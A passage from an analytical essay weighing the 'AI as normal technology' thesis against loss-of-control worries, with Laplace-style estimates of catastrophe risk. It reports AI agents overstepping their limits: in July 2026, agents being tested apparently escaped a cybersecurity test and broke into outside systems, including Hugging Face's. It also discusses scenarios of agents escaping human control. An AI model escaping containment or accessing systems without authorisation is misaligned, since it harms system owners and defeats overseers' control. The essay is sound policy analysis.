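Narayanan and Kapoor also made two narrower predictions that are easier to get wrong. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. On ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of human and AI forecasts, the best human forecasters were still ahead in October 2025, but its organisers projected that AI would draw level around the end of 2026. The forecasting prediction could still hold then, though perhaps not for long. The persuasion prediction is almost untested, because researchers usually ask participants to change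 an opinion or give up a small sum, such as a £20 bonus, and it would be unethical to try to talk them into something really harmful.

None of this is much evidence about loss of control. Kapoor and Narayanan admit in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their reply to Thompson, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. An AI agent that gets out of a test doesn't have to wait either, because it needs one security hole rather than the 40 years of reorganisation that the factory owners needed.

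### What the incidents of 2026 did to the thesis

The original essay also argued that AI's risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. But the agents that broke into outside systems in July 2026 were still being tested, and nobody had deployed them on those systems or decided to give them access. The break-ins are direct evidence against that part of the thesis, although the damage was small.

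Some engineers blamed negligence. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident, and that talk of machines with intentions lets the company avoid responsibility. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that companies had run tests like this for years, but that the models had now become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. Both are probably right, because a badly isolated test does no harm until the model being tested is capable of getting out.

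The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from Perrow's term for accidents that even careful operators cannot rule out. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" in a very different sense.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave their own answer on 14 September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They think known methods would have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, but say controlling AI agents is not a solved problem. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with more capable agents, provided companies and governments invest enough in it. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how those companies are run.

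In 2025 they expected market forces to do the most to make companies control their AI, because badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth buying. They also wanted regulation to help, so this isn't a reversal. But their optimism now depends much more openly on companies spending time and money on control, which companies racing against competitors have an obvious reason to avoid.

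### Russell's question

Stuart Russell, one of the computer scientists behind the off-switch game, asks how people can keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he calls this the gorilla problem. Gorillas share an ancestor with us but now survive only where people let them, even though hardly anyone wishes them harm.

"Forever" makes the question much harder. Suppose the safeguards on such a machine have a chance of only 1 in 1,000 of failing in any given year. The chance that they fail at least once in 1,000 years is

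1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A single failure matters this much only if people cannot recover from it, which is what Russell is worried about.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise. They argue that modern people are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because they have better tools and knowledge, not better brains, and that AI is another such tool. The fair comparison is therefore between an AI system working alone and people working with AI. They also think that in some tasks, such as predicting elections, chance limits how well anyone can do, so a smarter machine could do little better than people.

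They concede that this fails in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than accept the program's move. They think few important tasks are like that, and that when a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a reactor, people can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part. I expect computer security to be more like chess than they allow, though, because hundreds of agents can probe a network faster than its defenders can read the logs.

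*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* raises a related doubt. When machines took over muscle work in the Industrial Revolution, people moved to brain work, but if machines take over that too, people may have no other work to move to. Narayanan expects them to specify what AI should do and check what it has done, much as a crane operator directs a machine that does the lifting. Unlike a crane, though, AI may be able to plan the building, so the comparison holds only as long as people remain better than AI at deciding and checking. Narayanan thinks they will, because judgments with no clear right answer are hard to automate.

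Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, takes a view closer to Russell's. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, he predicts that some agents will end up with nobody controlling them or answering for them, and that people will have to coexist with them. He warns that even if people found the hardware running a harmful agent, it might be in a foreign data centre that their government had no power to shut down.

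Narayanan thinks people who talk this way give up too early. He says it would already be dystopian for AI systems to own companies and hire and fire people, however well aligned they were, so the sensible response is to forbid it. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the outcome as inevitable, but it requires governments to forbid something profitable and their rivals to do the same.

### Did earlier technologies need people to act?

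The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that AI differs from every earlier tool because it can make decisions by itself, whereas a bomb cannot decide whom to kill. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported it as a malfunction. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Because the weapons could not fire themselves, a person could still doubt the computer's warning.

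Harari's claim is too broad as a statement about all earlier technology. A landmine in the ground or a wolfsnail loose on an island can do harm without anyone doing anything further, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded although nobody in the building wanted it to. None of these, however, could work out a new plan when people tried to stop them. Corporations can, but they need people to carry the plan out. If AI is an exception, it is because it might both work out a new plan and carry it out without people.

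Kapoor and Narayanan draw a different contrast with nuclear weapons. Governments could limit the spread of the bomb, with great effort, because it requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI requires nothing equivalent and that rivals can match the best models within months. Thompson thinks AI's dangerous abilities justify extraordinary rules on what companies may release, partly because those abilities can surprise even the developers. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such rules would delay the spread of these abilities by a few months at most and would have to become steadily harsher. They would rather put the effort into resilience, such as repairing the software of hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

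But if AI is harder to restrict than nuclear weapons, that is also a reason to fear it more. The two kinds of precaution can also conflict. Making powerful models widely available helps defenders and prevents a few companies from holding all the power, but it could also make a superintelligence harder to contain, as the 2025 essay acknowledges.

### Judging by what people can no longer do

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon escapes human control. Chin and colleagues avoid choosing between the two views by focusing on people instead of machines. Loss of control is old and doesn't require superintelligence, so they would judge a situation by what people can no longer do.

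Their examples include an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy and Dutch systems that wrongly flagged benefits applicants as possible fraudsters. Neither involved anything close to superintelligence. The airline lost a little money, while a family wrongly accused of fraud may lose the ability to plan its life. Ranking these systems by intelligence would not show that difference.

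The approach also leads to a fairly calm description of the events of July 2026. OpenAI lost control of its agents, and Hugging Face lost control of who could see some of its data, but humanity as a whole could still do everything it could before.

Some theorists think there was never any control to lose. Chin and colleagues cite Watson and Brezovec, who argue that nobody can command a political system from outside and that people can only disturb it and see how it responds. Chin and colleagues answer that someone who knows how to disturb a system so that it reliably moves the right way controls it, if imperfectly. That seems right, and most parents and governments rely on this kind of control.

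The approach's weakness is that it detects a loss only after the loss has begun. That may be early enough for slow changes, such as officials forgetting how to make decisions without AI. But Russell's question is about a loss that people could not reverse, and a test of what people can still do might reveal no problem before it happened.

### Were the earlier alarms false?

Many people dismiss the fear of AI because earlier alarms about technology came to nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan describe two from the 1990s. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. The US government also restricted encryption software because criminals might use it to hide messages. It later dropped those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

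How much should such a record reassure us? The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this kind of problem. Suppose that we start with no idea how likely a catastrophe is, so that we treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. If *n* feared technologies have produced *s* catastrophes, the chance that the next one will produce a catastrophe is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

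With 20 feared technologies and no catastrophes, the estimated chance that the next one causes a catastrophe is 1/22, or about 4.5 percent. A record without catastrophes lowers the estimate but never brings it to zero, because a small risk would quite often produce the same record. The risk also accumulates over many technologies. The chance that the next 20 are all safe is 21/22 × 22/23 × … × 40/41 = 21/41, so the chance of at least one catastrophe among them is almost half.

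The number 20 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on what we decide to count.

| What goes into the count | Technologies | Catastrophes | Chance for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feared technologies in general | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
| Every technology that ever alarmed anybody | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Only those that might have killed most people | 4 | 0 | 17% |
| Feared technologies, if leaded petrol counts as a catastrophe | 20 | 1 | 9% |
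| Machines that can outthink people | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The last figure is just the assumption we started with, so it provides no evidence. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology will use one of the upper rows, and someone who thinks it is an exception will use the bottom one, so the calculation cannot settle their disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on this calculation. They argue that there is no useful set of similar past events for estimating AI risk, which counts against a confident estimate of zero as much as against one of 10 percent.

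They do call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be exactly zero. To account for this, suppose we start with a 1/2 chance that no technology of this kind can cause a catastrophe. In that case 20 safe cases are certain, whereas if catastrophe is possible, Laplace's assumptions give them a probability of 1/21. The record therefore reduces the chance that catastrophe is possible from 1/2 to 1/22. If it is possible, the risk from the next technology is 1/22, so the overall risk is 1/22 × 1/22, or about 0.2 percent. That is far lower, but it would still be alarming if the catastrophe were human extinction.

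Another problem is that only survivors can compile the record. If 1,000 worlds each developed 20 technologies, every one with a 10 percent chance of killing everybody, about 122 worlds would survive, and their historians would all report that no technology had ever killed everybody. If the chance were 1 percent, about 818 worlds would survive, and their historians would report the same thing. Some philosophers say that survivors learn nothing from this record, while others say that being alive is some evidence of living in a safer world, since more of those survive. The problem mostly disappears for disasters that leave plenty of people alive to record them, and survivors can still see near misses such as Petrov's.

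Some of the 20 cases may not be finished. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945 without destroying civilisation, but they could still do so next year, so it is premature to count them as a safe outcome.

The record also reflects the precautions people took because they were alarmed. Ozone loss would have been far worse if governments had ignored the warnings about CFCs, and the biologists who met at Asilomar changed how they worked before anyone knew whether the danger was real. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion correcting software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong on 1 January. Italy and Russia had spent much less and also had few problems, so some of that work was probably unnecessary. Nobody knows how often precautions prevented a catastrophe. If they did so in just two of the 20 cases, the estimated chance of catastrophe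 for a technology that gets no precautions rises to 3/22, or about 14 percent.
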